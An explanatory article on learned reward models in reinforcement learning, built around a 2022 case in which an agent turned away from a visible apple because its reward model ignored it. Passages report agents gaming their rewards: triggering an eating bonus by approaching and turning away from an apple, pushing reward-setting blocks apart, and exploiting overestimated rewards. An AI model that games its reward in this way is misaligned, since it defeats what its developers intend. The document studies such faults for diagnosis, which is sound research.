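# Reward models that do not respond to task-relevant objects

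## How an agent acts on a learned reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, which may be a robot or a program, to collect as much as it can of a numerical score called the reward. For many tasks nobody can write the reward as a formula, so developers train a neural network, called a reward model, to estimate it from people's judgements. The agent acts on these estimates and can only do as well as they allow. If the estimates hardly change when an object the task depends on comes into view, the agent may pass the object by. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports such a case from DeepMind, in which an agent with an apple in view turned round and headed the other way.

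### Observations, actions and return

Suppose someone asks a robot arm to fetch a cup from a table. Several times a second, the arm receives an observation, made up of a camera image and the position of its gripper, and responds with an action. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a paper on planning with real robot arms, an action is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for its opening or closing. The rule for choosing actions from observations is the policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a mapping from everything the agent has observed and done so far to a probability for each possible next action.

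Each step also brings a reward. What the agent should make large is the return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 as much as an immediate one, so other things being equal, the arm does better if it reaches the cup soon. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the field's standard objective as the discounted sum of rewards, averaged over the randomness in the policy and the world.

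### Why the reward has to be learned

A video game's program can award points, but a robot asked to bring someone a cup has no such program, so its reward has to be a function of its sensors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) notes that it is unclear how to construct such a function even for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. For the cup, the function would have to determine from pixels what counts as a cup, whether the gripper is holding it and whether the person has received it. A developer could use a cruder reward, such as a point for every second the gripper is closed and raised, but the robot would also earn points for lifting a spoon or raising a closed, empty gripper.

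The true reward is the score that the person intends, whether or not anyone can write it down. The reward model learns from human feedback to predict the true reward, and its output is the predicted reward. Leike and colleagues describe this arrangement as separating the "What?" from the "How?". People teach the model what to achieve, and the agent works out how. Their case for it rests on the explicit assumption that, for many tasks, people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the behaviour. This assumption seems safe for the cup, since someone who could not steer the arm can still see whether it is holding a cup.

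Christiano and colleagues rule out having a person score every step because reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the reward model scored the rest. How well a reward model scores behavior that no person has judged depends on which situations people did judge and what the model learned from them.

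### What people give the model to learn from

A common request is for a comparison. A person watches two short clips, A and B, and picks the better one. To learn from the choice, the training procedure needs a link between predicted rewards and the probability of each answer, and the usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R̂(A) for the predicted return of clip A, the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps. Then

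$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}$$

where the left-hand side is the probability that the person prefers A to B. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two predicted returns. If the returns are equal the probability is 0.5; a lead of 1 for clip A raises it to 0.73, and a lead of 3 to 0.95. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points gives the odds of a win. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people really made become as probable as possible under the formula. They used clips of one to two seconds and left out the discount, which amounts to assuming that the person does not care when in the clip the good things happen.

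The predicted preference between two clips depends only on the difference between their total predicted rewards. If the clips are equally long, adding the same constant to the predicted reward of every step doesn't change that difference, so the zero point of such a reward is arbitrary.

The Bradley-Terry formula is still used in robotics. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses it unchanged and labels ties as 0.5. *Robometer* (2026), which presents a general-purpose reward model for robots, departs from it. Bradley-Terry scores each video separately and compares the two only in the training loss. Robometer's network instead takes both videos as input and directly predicts which one is preferred, so it can compare them frame by frame. On the paper's own out-of-distribution test, this change raised the model's score for ranking trajectories from 0.325 to 0.655.

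A reward sketch provides more information per minute of a person's time. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*. An annotator moves through a video of the robot and draws a curve that shows how far the task has progressed at each moment. For the cup, the curve would rise as the gripper approaches, rise further at the grasp and peak at the handover. One annotator can label hundreds of frames a minute. Annotators agreed well on which of two moments in the same video was better but often differed in how high they drew the whole curve, so Cabi and colleagues trained their model on the order of the frames and on whether a frame showed success, not on the exact heights. Rahtz and colleagues did train on the heights, using a scale from -1 to 1. Sketches work well for tasks with visible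 progress, but poorly for walking, which is repetitive, and for tasks in which speed matters.

Labels require less detail from users. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), which introduced the ReQueST method of asking people about simulated behaviour, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues had simulated users label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A classifier learns to predict the label, and the predicted reward is the average of the labels' fixed values, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. If good is worth 1, neutral 0 and unsafe -1, a step rated 70% good, 20% neutral and 10% unsafe has a predicted reward of 0.6. The drawback of such simple labels is that "neutral" may cover both an arm halfway to the cup and an arm facing the wall.

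People can also demonstrate the task, usually by steering the robot themselves. Inverse reinforcement learning then looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is good. Yu and colleagues stress that this problem has no unique answer, because different rewards can explain the same behaviour. If the cup stands at the left end of the table in all of a dozen demonstrations, a reward for holding the cup and a reward for closing the gripper at the left end of the table fit them equally well. Demonstrations can also fail, as about 15% of those in the data of Cabi and colleagues did.

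### From predicted reward to behaviour

A reward model scores behaviour but does not choose actions. One way to use it is to train a policy, which in this case is a second neural network that chooses the actions. The reward model scores the results, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The policy can also be trained on recordings of past behaviour. Cabi and colleagues used a reward model to score all of their stored robot recordings, more than 400 hours, for a new task, then trained the policy on the scored recordings without running the robot.

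*World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes work that replaces expensive practice on a physical robot with practice inside a learned simulator. *HaWMPO* (2026), for example, trains a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. This network acts in video that another network generates, and a reward model scores the generated frames. A further network estimates how much of the video is hallucinated so that the method can adjust the rewards. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) proposes dropping the reward model and using the mismatch between the images that a policy predicts and those that a separate model predicts for the policy's actions as feedback.

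After training, the policy can fetch cups without the reward model, but the reward model's errors have already shaped the policy's weights.

The other way keeps the reward model in the loop at the moment of action. It needs a dynamics model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next, given its past observations and its actions. Feeding the predictions back in produces a whole sequence of future observations, which researchers call an imagined rollout. A planner compares such rollouts and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. The most common form of this is model predictive control, and for the cup it runs as follows:

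1. Starting from the current camera image, the planner generates many candidate sequences of actions.
2. The dynamics model predicts what the camera would show during each of them. In one rollout the gripper closes on the cup, in another it drifts towards the kettle, in a third it hardly moves.
3. The reward model scores every predicted image, and the discounted sum of the scores is the predicted return of the rollout.
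4. The arm carries out the opening part of the best sequence. Then it looks again, and the planner starts afresh.

Rahtz and colleagues used 128 candidates of 100 steps each with a discount of 0.99, and their agent carried out 50 steps before it planned again. Most planners commit to less. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, apply only the first action of the winning sequence. They also search less blindly, with the cross-entropy method, which draws new candidates from the neighbourhood of those that scored well and repeats this over several rounds. (Formally the whole loop is a policy too, since it leads from observations to actions, but people mostly keep the word for a trained network.)

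Chua and colleagues see an advantage in the dynamics model not depending on the reward. The same model can be used for fetching the cup and for wiping the table. However, the dynamics model and the reward model can also fail separately. Even if the dynamics model predicts the cup accurately, the reward model may score that prediction incorrectly.

Some of the newest robot planners do not use a learned reward to score rollouts. *V-JEPA 2* and its successor score a rollout by how close its last predicted state comes to a photograph of the finished task. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) tested the successor on real arms in grasping, lifting and pick-and-place. This scoring method is a good solution when such a photograph is available. Results from these systems are good evidence about prediction and search, but they cannot establish how reward models behave.

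### Where the chain can break

When a robot fails to fetch a cup, the cause may be poor prediction. The cup may blur or vanish in the imagined rollouts, or the dynamics model may get the effect of an action wrong. Zholus and colleagues found that error in the imagined rollouts was strongly correlated with planning success. With models of fewer than 2 billion parameters, the arm often accidentally opened its gripper after a grasp and dropped the object, but with larger models the gripper stayed closed. They kept the image encoder fixed and changed little in the planner besides how far ahead it looked, so the difference very probably comes from prediction quality.

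Search can fail even when prediction is sound, because the planner can only choose among the candidates it has generated. In the experiments of Rahtz and colleagues, every candidate consisted of some turns in one direction followed by forward movement to the end, so no single plan could include another turn after the agent set off. If an arm has to rise over a bowl and come down on the cup, random sampling may not produce a candidate that does both.

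An agent that runs a trained policy does not search when it acts, but its training may have gone wrong even under a correct reward. Yu and colleagues explain that a reward given only when the goal is reached is typically so rare that the policy gets almost nothing to learn from. Even a perfect reward for holding a cup has no effect if the arm never happens to reach the cup during training. A policy may also learn the task on one table and fail on another.

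People first notice the errors that make the reward too high. Cabi and colleagues call these "delusions". In early rounds, their reward model gave high scores to unwanted behaviour, and the policies exploited this, which made the errors obvious. Errors that make the reward too low are harder to notice. Suppose that the dynamics model renders the cup sharply and that one candidate plan ends with the gripper closed around it. If the reward model returns the same number that it would for an empty table, grasping the cup does not raise the plan's score.

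## An agent that saw an apple and turned away

An agent that learns by trial and error has to enter dangerous states, such as driving off a cliff, before it can learn to avoid them. To prevent this, Rahtz and colleagues used ReQueST, a method in which people judge imagined rollouts so that the agent can first meet dangerous states in a learned simulator. Reddy and colleagues had shown that the method worked in a simple navigation task and a 2D racing game, with a program supplying the labels. Rahtz and colleagues' 2022 experiment used it in a 3D world seen through the agent's own camera, with people supplying all the data. The method mostly worked, and the apple incident comes from an appendix about its failures.

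### The arena and its hazards

The agent moves around a small virtual arena, which it sees as images of 96 by 72 pixels. It can go forwards or backwards and turn left or right. Two green apples lie in the open, and a third sits behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent eats an apple by coming close to it, and the apple then disappears. An episode lasts at most 900 steps, about 15 seconds of play, and ends early if the agent eats the apple behind the gate. The agent's starting position, the locations of the two apples in the open, and the colours of the walls and floor vary between episodes.

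In the "cliff edge" version, the arena has no outer walls, so the agent can fall off, which ends the episode. In the "dangerous blocks" version, two red blocks stand on the floor, and the distance between them sets the reward that a conventional agent receives during training. An agent that bumps into a block can therefore change its own reward, and any contact counts as unsafe. Each version comes in three sizes. The apples are equally far from the starting point in all three, but the edge or the blocks are closer in the smaller arenas, which makes the task harder.

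### From human play to a deployed agent

Twenty contractors each spent eight hours steering the agent around the arena. Their instructions were to explore as thoroughly as possible without falling or touching a block, and to eat apples only some of the time. The dynamics model learned from recordings of these sessions, which contained about 15,000 trajectories with 10 million frames.

The reward model took far less human time. One contractor spent eight hours drawing reward sketches for 500 clips that the dynamics model had generated from random actions. Each sketch was a curve that was supposed to rise as the nearest visible apple came closer and drop to the bottom near a hazard. A fairly small network with 2.2 million parameters then learned to predict the height of the curve from one frame at a time.

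A second round added 200 clips and two hours of sketching. For these clips, Rahtz and colleagues searched for the actions that led to the highest or lowest predicted reward. This is a good way to find scenes that the reward model scores far too high, which an agent would otherwise exploit. But it seems unlikely to find an apple that the reward model doesn't respond to, because bringing that apple into view neither raises nor lowers the predicted reward.

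An agent that followed the sketches perfectly would walk up to an apple and stay there, because eating the apple would remove both it and its reward. The developers therefore gave the agent a hand-written bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 or more and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it usually does when the agent eats an apple.

The sketches go no higher than 1, so with a discount of 0.99, even a perfect 100-step rollout earns only about 63 points without the bonus. A bonus in the first 40 steps outweighs everything else in the plan. But the bonus depends on the reward model too, so if the predicted reward stays low next to an apple, the plan loses both the reward for approaching the apple and the bonus for eating it.

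At deployment, the planner from the previous section controlled the agent. It replans every 50 steps, so a full episode contains only 18 planning decisions.

### Results

In the cliff edge arenas, the agent ate about two of the three apples per episode. An agent that moved at random ate about one and fell off in roughly half of its test episodes. The developers also trained a conventional reinforcement learning agent, which gained a point for every apple and lost one for every fall. It ate all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform.

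Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes the contractors made while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues discarded every recording that contained a mistake and repeated the whole procedure, the agent was about as safe as before.

They also tried replacing the sketches with the labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral". The agent trained on these labels ate barely one apple, largely because so few clips showed the agent eating one. With sketches, performance levelled off after about 250, so more of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

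The conventional agent hardly performed the task in the dangerous blocks arenas. It pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode. Only the ReQueST agents could do the task, although they touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where the blocks are hard to avoid.

The evidence that the reward model failed comes from individual episodes. An average of two apples out of three does not show which apple the agent missed, or why. The planner may be responsible, because the gated apple requires a detour to the button, and within a single plan this planner can only turn and then go straight ahead.

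### The incident

In one episode, the agent could see an apple but turned and moved away from it. Rahtz and colleagues examined the rollouts that the planner had generated and rejected. They report that the agent did "consider" going to the apple, meaning that at least one candidate plan led there. The planner rejected it "because the reward model did not respond to the apple".

This finding largely rules out the rest of the system as the cause. The search had produced a suitable plan, and the dynamics model had presumably generated a recognisable apple, since otherwise it would have been hard to tell from the rollout that the agent was going to one. But the predicted reward did not rise as the agent approached the apple. Without that rise, walking up to the apple scores no higher than walking up to a bare wall. Small differences in the scores of other things then decide which plan the agent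 follows, so it can turn away from an apple even when there is nothing attractive in the other direction.

The account is only two sentences long and does not include the predicted rewards of the chosen and rejected plans. Besides failing to respond to the apple, the reward model may have scored something in the opposite direction too high, which would have led the agent that way.

### The more common mistakes

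The same appendix describes what else went wrong with the reward model. In the worst cases it did not respond to an apple that was "clearly in view", which matches the incident closely. Rahtz and colleagues call this rare. Three other faults were more common:

- The predicted reward fluctuated along with the predicted images. The dynamics model sometimes made apples shimmer in and out of existence as the agent moved, and the reward followed.
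- The predicted reward did not rise steadily as the agent approached an apple. A dip along the way can make a plan that passes the apple at a distance score higher than one that goes right up to it.
- The exact values were wrong. A reward model that returns 0.65 next to an apple may still rank every frame correctly, but the bonus needs 0.7 and never arrives. (The bonus could also fail the other way, since the agent sometimes triggered it without eating anything.)

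In all of these cases the reward model does respond to the apple, although unreliably. The flickering is arguably not a mistake by the reward model, because a low score is correct if the apple has vanished from the predicted image.

### How far the evidence goes

The appendix gives no count of the cases in which the reward model did not respond at all. For each version and size of the arena, the evaluation had 15 runs of 100 episodes, or up to 27,000 planning decisions, so "rare" could mean a handful of cases or several hundred. People who inspect failures are also likely to miss some cases, such as when the agent ignores one apple but later eats another.

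The cause is also uncertain. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that the reward model's difficulties were mainly due to the poor images from the dynamics model. This is plausible because the contractor drew the sketches while watching those images, under instructions to treat a half-missing apple as absent, and the reward model later had to score similar images during planning. But they also acknowledge in the appendix that people may find it hard to sketch precise values consistently, and they make no firm recommendation.

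The suspicion concerns the reward model's mistakes as a group. It explains the flickering well, but it is a weaker explanation for why the agent turned away from an apple clearly in view, unless the apple was clear in the camera image and blurred in the rollout. Even then, it would be unclear whether the blur caused the error during planning or earlier, when the reward model was learning how much reward an apple gives.

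Even a dynamics model trained on 100,000 trajectories still showed some of the blur, and Rahtz and colleagues concluded that the limiting factor was probably the network's design rather than the amount of training data. If they were right, better simulators should produce better reward models.

### Reward learning in newer simulators

Learned simulators have improved greatly since then. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft entirely from recordings, by practising inside a learned simulator. The simulator runs in real time and predicts many of the game's mechanics accurately, but it has a short memory and often gets the player's inventory wrong.

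The most informative comparison for the 2022 suspicion comes from robotics. In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies in seven learned simulators with three kinds of reward: a learned visual scorer, a general vision-language model and similarity to a picture of the goal. They then tested the policies in a conventional simulator. On a bell-pressing task, the policy succeeded 44% of the time before this training and between 48% and 75% afterwards, depending on the simulator and reward used. The choice of simulator made a difference of more than 20 percentage points when the reward was held fixed, while the choice of reward made a difference of at most 13 points within the same simulator.

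This only loosely supports the view that the simulator is often the weaker part. Each combination ran with a single fixed seed, and the scores are the best each run reached. A policy trained in the conventional simulator reached 87%, but it also had that simulator's own reward, so the remaining gap cannot be attributed to the learned simulators alone. Success rates also do not show whether any of the rewards ignored an object.

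*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to the 2022 experiment, changed the clips and kept the simulator simple. A person drove a racing car inside a learned simulator for about five minutes, mistakes included, and people then judged clips from these drives. To isolate the effect of the clips, the experimenters compared this approach with ReQueST using the same simple labels for both. The human-driven clips were more varied (25.64 against 14.38 on a measure of how much the states within a clip differ). The resulting agent scored higher, but the statistical evidence for this is weak (p = 0.06). The agents left the road about equally often.

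In tests that used comparisons instead of labels, Kazantzidis and colleagues also deliberately made their simulator worse. Trained on 25 recorded episodes instead of 600, it could barely draw a turn, yet the car still drove surprisingly well. With 10 episodes, the driving failed. So a reward model can be useful even with a poor simulator, at least when the task is to stay on a grey road and off green grass. A poor simulator is more likely to leave out a small apple in a low-resolution image.

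A related idea is to choose clips based on what the reward model has yet to learn. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes showing people pairs of simulated clips for which their preference is hard to predict, while avoiding situations where the simulator is unreliable. In principle, this could lead to questions about a neglected apple, but only if the reward model is uncertain about the apple's value rather than confident that it is worth nothing.

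Other projects now use a general model as the judge. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy in a learned video simulator and used GPT-4o to judge from the generated frames whether each attempt had succeeded. On a real robot, success at putting an eggplant into a blue sink rose from 4% to 72%. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent for video games and other virtual worlds. Google's Gemini scores recordings of the agent's play from 0 to 100, using a rubric that the developers adjusted to agree with a small set of human comparisons. The training data for these general models includes far more apples than a set of 700 sketches, so they should be less likely to miss one completely. They still make errors, and Sharma and colleagues warn that their judge's hallucinations can spoil the training.

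The reward can also be part of the simulator. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), a small network predicts the reward from the same internal representation that the simulator uses to generate its video. This is meant to make the scores match what the video shows. But if an object is missing from the representation, the video may not show it and the reward may not account for it.

Much of this recent work concerns false successes. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a policy reaches after it has changed, which is why *World-VLA-Loop* keeps retraining its simulator on the policy's new behaviour. *WoVR* (2026) describes long rollouts in which small errors accumulate until the robot appears to succeed at a task it would really fail. It starts some rollouts close to the critical moment,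 such as just before a grasp, so that errors have less time to build up. Shorter rollouts may also keep the image of an apple sharper, but they do not correct a reward model that gives the apple no value.

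## What it means for a reward model not to respond to an object

A low score next to an apple does not prove that the reward model has missed the apple. The walls may be a colour that lowers every score in the room, or a hazard nearby may pull the number down. To find out what the apple contributes, someone has to change the apple and leave everything else alone. The response to the apple's presence is then

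$$\Delta = \hat r(o_{\text{with}}) - \hat r(o_{\text{without}})$$

where r̂ is the predicted reward and the two observations differ only in whether they contain the apple. Moving the apple closer gives the response to distance, and swapping it for another object gives the response to identity.

A reward model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose it returns 0.5 whenever an apple is in view and 0 otherwise. It responds to the apple's presence but not its distance, so an agent that follows the reward will keep an apple in sight but may never walk up to it.

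A neural network almost never gives exactly the same output for two different images, so "no response" needs a threshold. That threshold should depend on how much the other differences between plans change the score. A response of 0.02 to the object is enough to decide between two plans that are otherwise tied, but not if a difference in the shade of the floor changes the score by 0.1 in the other direction.

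### Four patterns

The sketching instructions that Rahtz and colleagues gave their contractor are a convenient standard for comparison. On the scale from -1 to 1, the curve should be at 0 with no apple in view, 0.25 with an apple far away, and 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as the agent gets closer. The other rows of the table are made up and assume a task in which the agent should eat a green apple and leave a red one alone.

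| Predicted reward | No apple | Far | Close | Closer | Very close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As instructed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Flat | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Unstable | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong direction | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Right kind, wrong apple (approach to the red one) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

The apple incident resulted from a flat curve. With the unstable curve, the agent may set off correctly and then stop, because stopping earns more. Over four steps, walking all the way earns 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2.0, while stopping at "close" and staying there earns 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.4.

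A response in the wrong direction can be worse than none, because the agent then works against the task. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Its reward model learned from about 52,000 comparisons. In nearly all of them, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference between spoon and mouth falls together with the distance. The model learned the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. The model was still right on 97.6% of held-out comparisons. The resulting policy succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. Because the reward model nevertheless gave the worse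 policy a higher average return (277 against 124), a failure of reinforcement learning cannot be the explanation.

The last row looks perfect except that the agent is approaching the wrong apple. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a robotic example in which Robometer scored opening the upper drawer as highly as opening the middle one, which the instruction named.

### Gaps, false positives and justified indifference

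A missing response is a fault only if the true reward does change. If the true reward changes when the apple changes but the predicted reward does not, there is a reward gap. If neither changes, the reward model is right not to respond, just as it should not respond to the colour of the walls. A false positive is a high predicted reward for behaviour that does not deserve it. The wrong apple involves both faults, because the model does not respond to the apple's identity and so predicts too high a reward for eating the red one.

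A reward gap and a false positive can lead to similar behavior. Rahtz and colleagues found that their agent sometimes walked up to an apple, which raised the predicted reward above the threshold for a bonus, and then turned sharply away, so that the reward dropped and the agent received the bonus. It could then look back at the apple and repeat the trick. As in the incident, the agent turns away from a visible apple, but the trick only works if the reward model responds strongly to apples. Removing the apple from the rollouts would distinguish the two cases, because the score would fall sharply for the trick but change little in the incident.

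It is sometimes hard to tell when a reward model is right not to respond to an object. Under the contractor's instructions, a second apple added no height to the sketch, so when one apple is right in front of the agent, removing another should not change the predicted reward. A reward model whose prediction stays the same has learned its sketches correctly. Only the bonus gave the agent a reason to move on to the next apple.

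### Three hard cases

While developing their reward model, Rahtz and colleagues checked whether it responded to the apple behind the gate when the gate was closed. The right result isn't obvious. The sketching rule bases the reward on the nearest visible apple, so the reward should rise as the agent walks up to the gate. But the agent can't eat this apple until it has stepped on the button, so a rising reward could leave it standing in front of a closed gate. If the true reward measures progress towards eating, the gated apple should mainly affect the reward for walking to the button, which should be lower when there is nothing behind the gate. A test limited to the approach to the gate would not detect this difference.

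When an apple is behind the agent, the image is the same as it would be without the apple, so a reward model that scores one frame at a time has a response of exactly zero, as the sketching rules require. The response should appear once a plan turns the agent round, so the comparison has to cover a whole rollout. If the dynamics model no longer represents the apple and renders an empty wall, the comparison doesn't test the reward model. An agent should also lose reward by turning away. If looking at a distant apple earns 0.25 per step, looking at a wall instead for 100 steps should lose the agent about 16 points after discounting.

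In a task that gives reward only at the end, the reward should stay flat throughout the approach and rise when the agent eats the apple. When Rahtz and colleagues replaced the sketches with simple labels, they had to give the reward model five frames at a time, because eating is visible only as the apple's disappearance. Erasing the apple from frames in the middle of the approach should not affect such a model, but erasing it from every frame up to the moment of eating should remove the reward.

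### When a flat approach is harmless

A reward that arrives only at the end may be just as good as one that rises along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a developer can add without changing the best policy. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as how close the agent is to the apple. For a step from s to s′, the extra reward is

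$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When these rewards are discounted and summed, the potential of every state along the way appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. After T steps, what remains is

$$\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the horizon is unlimited, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The second term is the same for all plans that start in the same place, so their ranking does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that other additions are not guaranteed to preserve the ranking without further assumptions about the environment.

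Over a short horizon, the first term does not vanish. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for eating an apple on step 60, nothing before that, and γ = 0.99. For a planner that looks 100 steps ahead, walking to the apple is worth about 0.55 and turning away is worth 0. If the planner looks only 30 steps ahead, both plans are worth 0, so tiny errors in the reward model determine which one it picks. If we add a potential that climbs from 0 at the start to 1 at the apple and reaches 0.5 after 30 steps, the 30-step plan towards the apple is worth 0.99³⁰ × 0.5, or about 0.37, while a plan that turns away and gains no potential is still worth 0.

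The 2022 planner looked 100 steps ahead, which is less than two seconds of play. If it couldn't reach an apple in that time, it had only the reward for approaching to guide it. A trained policy depends less on such rewards, because reinforcement learning gradually passes the final reward back to earlier steps, provided the agent reaches the apple at all during training.

Reward sketches resemble potential-based shaping, but a sketch gives the agent the height of the curve at every step, even when it stands still. Shaping rewards the change in height and takes the reward back if the agent retreats. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) use shaping in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, a reward model for robot manipulation. They estimate the robot's progress at each moment and add the discounted change in that estimate to the task's own reward. Without the deduction for retreating, an agent can collect reward without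 reaching its goal. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls an agent that rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres because it earned reward for cycling towards its goal and lost none for cycling away.

Klassen also mentions a special case that makes flat curves harder to interpret. If the potential of each state is the best return the agent can still achieve from there, then in a deterministic world every step of a perfect approach earns exactly 0 and every wrong step earns a negative reward. Along the approach, this ideal reward is as flat as one that does not respond to apples, and the two differ only in how they score detours. A developer who finds a flat curve should therefore also score some alternative paths, over the same number of steps that the planner uses.

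### Measuring the response

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used three methods to find out what a reward model responds to. Gradient saliency calculates how much a very small change to each pixel would change the predicted reward. An occlusion map shows how much the predicted reward changes when each region of the image is blurred in turn. For counterfactual inputs, the experimenter builds scenes by hand, including ones that would never occur, and checks the predicted reward. The reward models in these experiments learned from the program's true rewards, so noisy human feedback cannot explain their faults.

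One of them scored moves in a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal block in one of two corners. The correct rule compares the images before and after the move to see whether the agent now covers a goal. The saliency map showed that the model used almost only the image after the move. This led Michaud and colleagues to suspect that the model instead output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 otherwise. That rule works in training because an agent standing on the goal hides it. Counterfactual scenes confirmed this. With the goal removed, the model output about 1 although the agent had not reached a goal. With two goals, it output about 0 although the agent had just reached one of them, and with many goals the output was negative.

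This model responds to the goal in the wrong direction by the definition above, because adding a goal lowers the score. Yet the agents that Michaud and colleagues trained on it did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a version of the grid with two goals. In that version, the model gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else, so reaching a goal was still the best action. The model would fail badly if the grid contained something that deletes goals, because the agent would go directly to it.

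Occlusion maps showed a similar shortcut in the Atari game *Seaquest*, where the reward model relied mainly on the score display. In *Breakout*, the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the model attended to the ball. Removing the display made the *Seaquest* predictions much noisier, but an agent trained on them still reached 58% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 41% when the display was present.

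Saliency misleads here because it treats every change in the output as equally important. Multiplying every reward by ten does not affect the agent's decisions, but swapping only the scores of the two best outcomes might change everything it does. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, therefore convert the reward into a simpler one with the same best policies before they plot it. A weak gradient over an apple also does not show that the score would stay the same if the apple were removed, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to pixels, and removing an apple is a large change. Saliency is more useful when the inputs are named quantities. In a simulated reaching task, Tien and colleagues could see from the gradient that the predicted reward rose with the vertical difference between arm and target, when it should have fallen.

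Removing an object is the more direct test, but blurring it out adds a patch to the image, and the reward model may respond to the patch. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes tests of driving policies in which researchers erased vehicles and other key objects with an image-generating network and discarded any edit that left a clue, such as the red glare of a tail light on the road. A leftover shadow would spoil a test of a reward model in the same way. In a simulator, researchers can avoid such traces by rendering the scene again. Luo and colleagues return the objects that the instruction does not name to their starting positions, render the scene again, and score the attempt a second time.

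A thorough test also includes changes that should not affect the score. Xu and colleagues made both kinds of change to recordings of successful robot runs to produce training data. They made the progress value negative when an edit replaced the target or showed an empty grasp, and left it unchanged when an edit changed the background or added an irrelevant object. They also left it unchanged for partial occlusion. The apple experiment counted a half-missing apple as absent, so there the same edit should lower the score to 0.

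Researchers who study reward models for text now use similar tests. *DynaCF* (2026) measures how far a reward model's preference for one answer over another shifts when an edit neutralises formatting, length or tone but keeps the content. Ideally, the preference does not shift. If no valid edit exists, the method sets this sensitivity to 0, the same value it gives a model that passed every test, so a developer who adapts the method to look for neglected objects should record the two cases separately. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes edits that remove one property of an answer at a time, with an instruction to return nothing if the removal would substantially change the rest.

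### The EPIC distance and its dependence on coverage

All these tests examine individual scenes. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a single number for how much two reward functions differ as a whole. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and it takes two steps. The first converts each reward into a standard form, so that any two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping become identical. The second takes a large sample of transitions, meaning steps from one state to the next, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards. The distance is

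$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The distance between two rewards is 0 when they differ only by shaping, a positive scale factor and a constant, and it is never more than 1. A change of scale therefore doesn't cause a false alarm, as it does with saliency. Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits how much true return the agent can lose by following the wrong reward, as long as the sample adequately covers the transitions that the best policies would produce.

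A neglected object violates that condition. In a made-up example, the reward is -1 near a hazard, +1 near an apple and 0 elsewhere, and a reward model gets the hazards right but always gives apples 0. If 10% of the sampled frames show a hazard, the correlation step alone gives the same reward model a distance of 0 when no frames show an apple, 0.16 when 1% do and 0.41 when 30% do.

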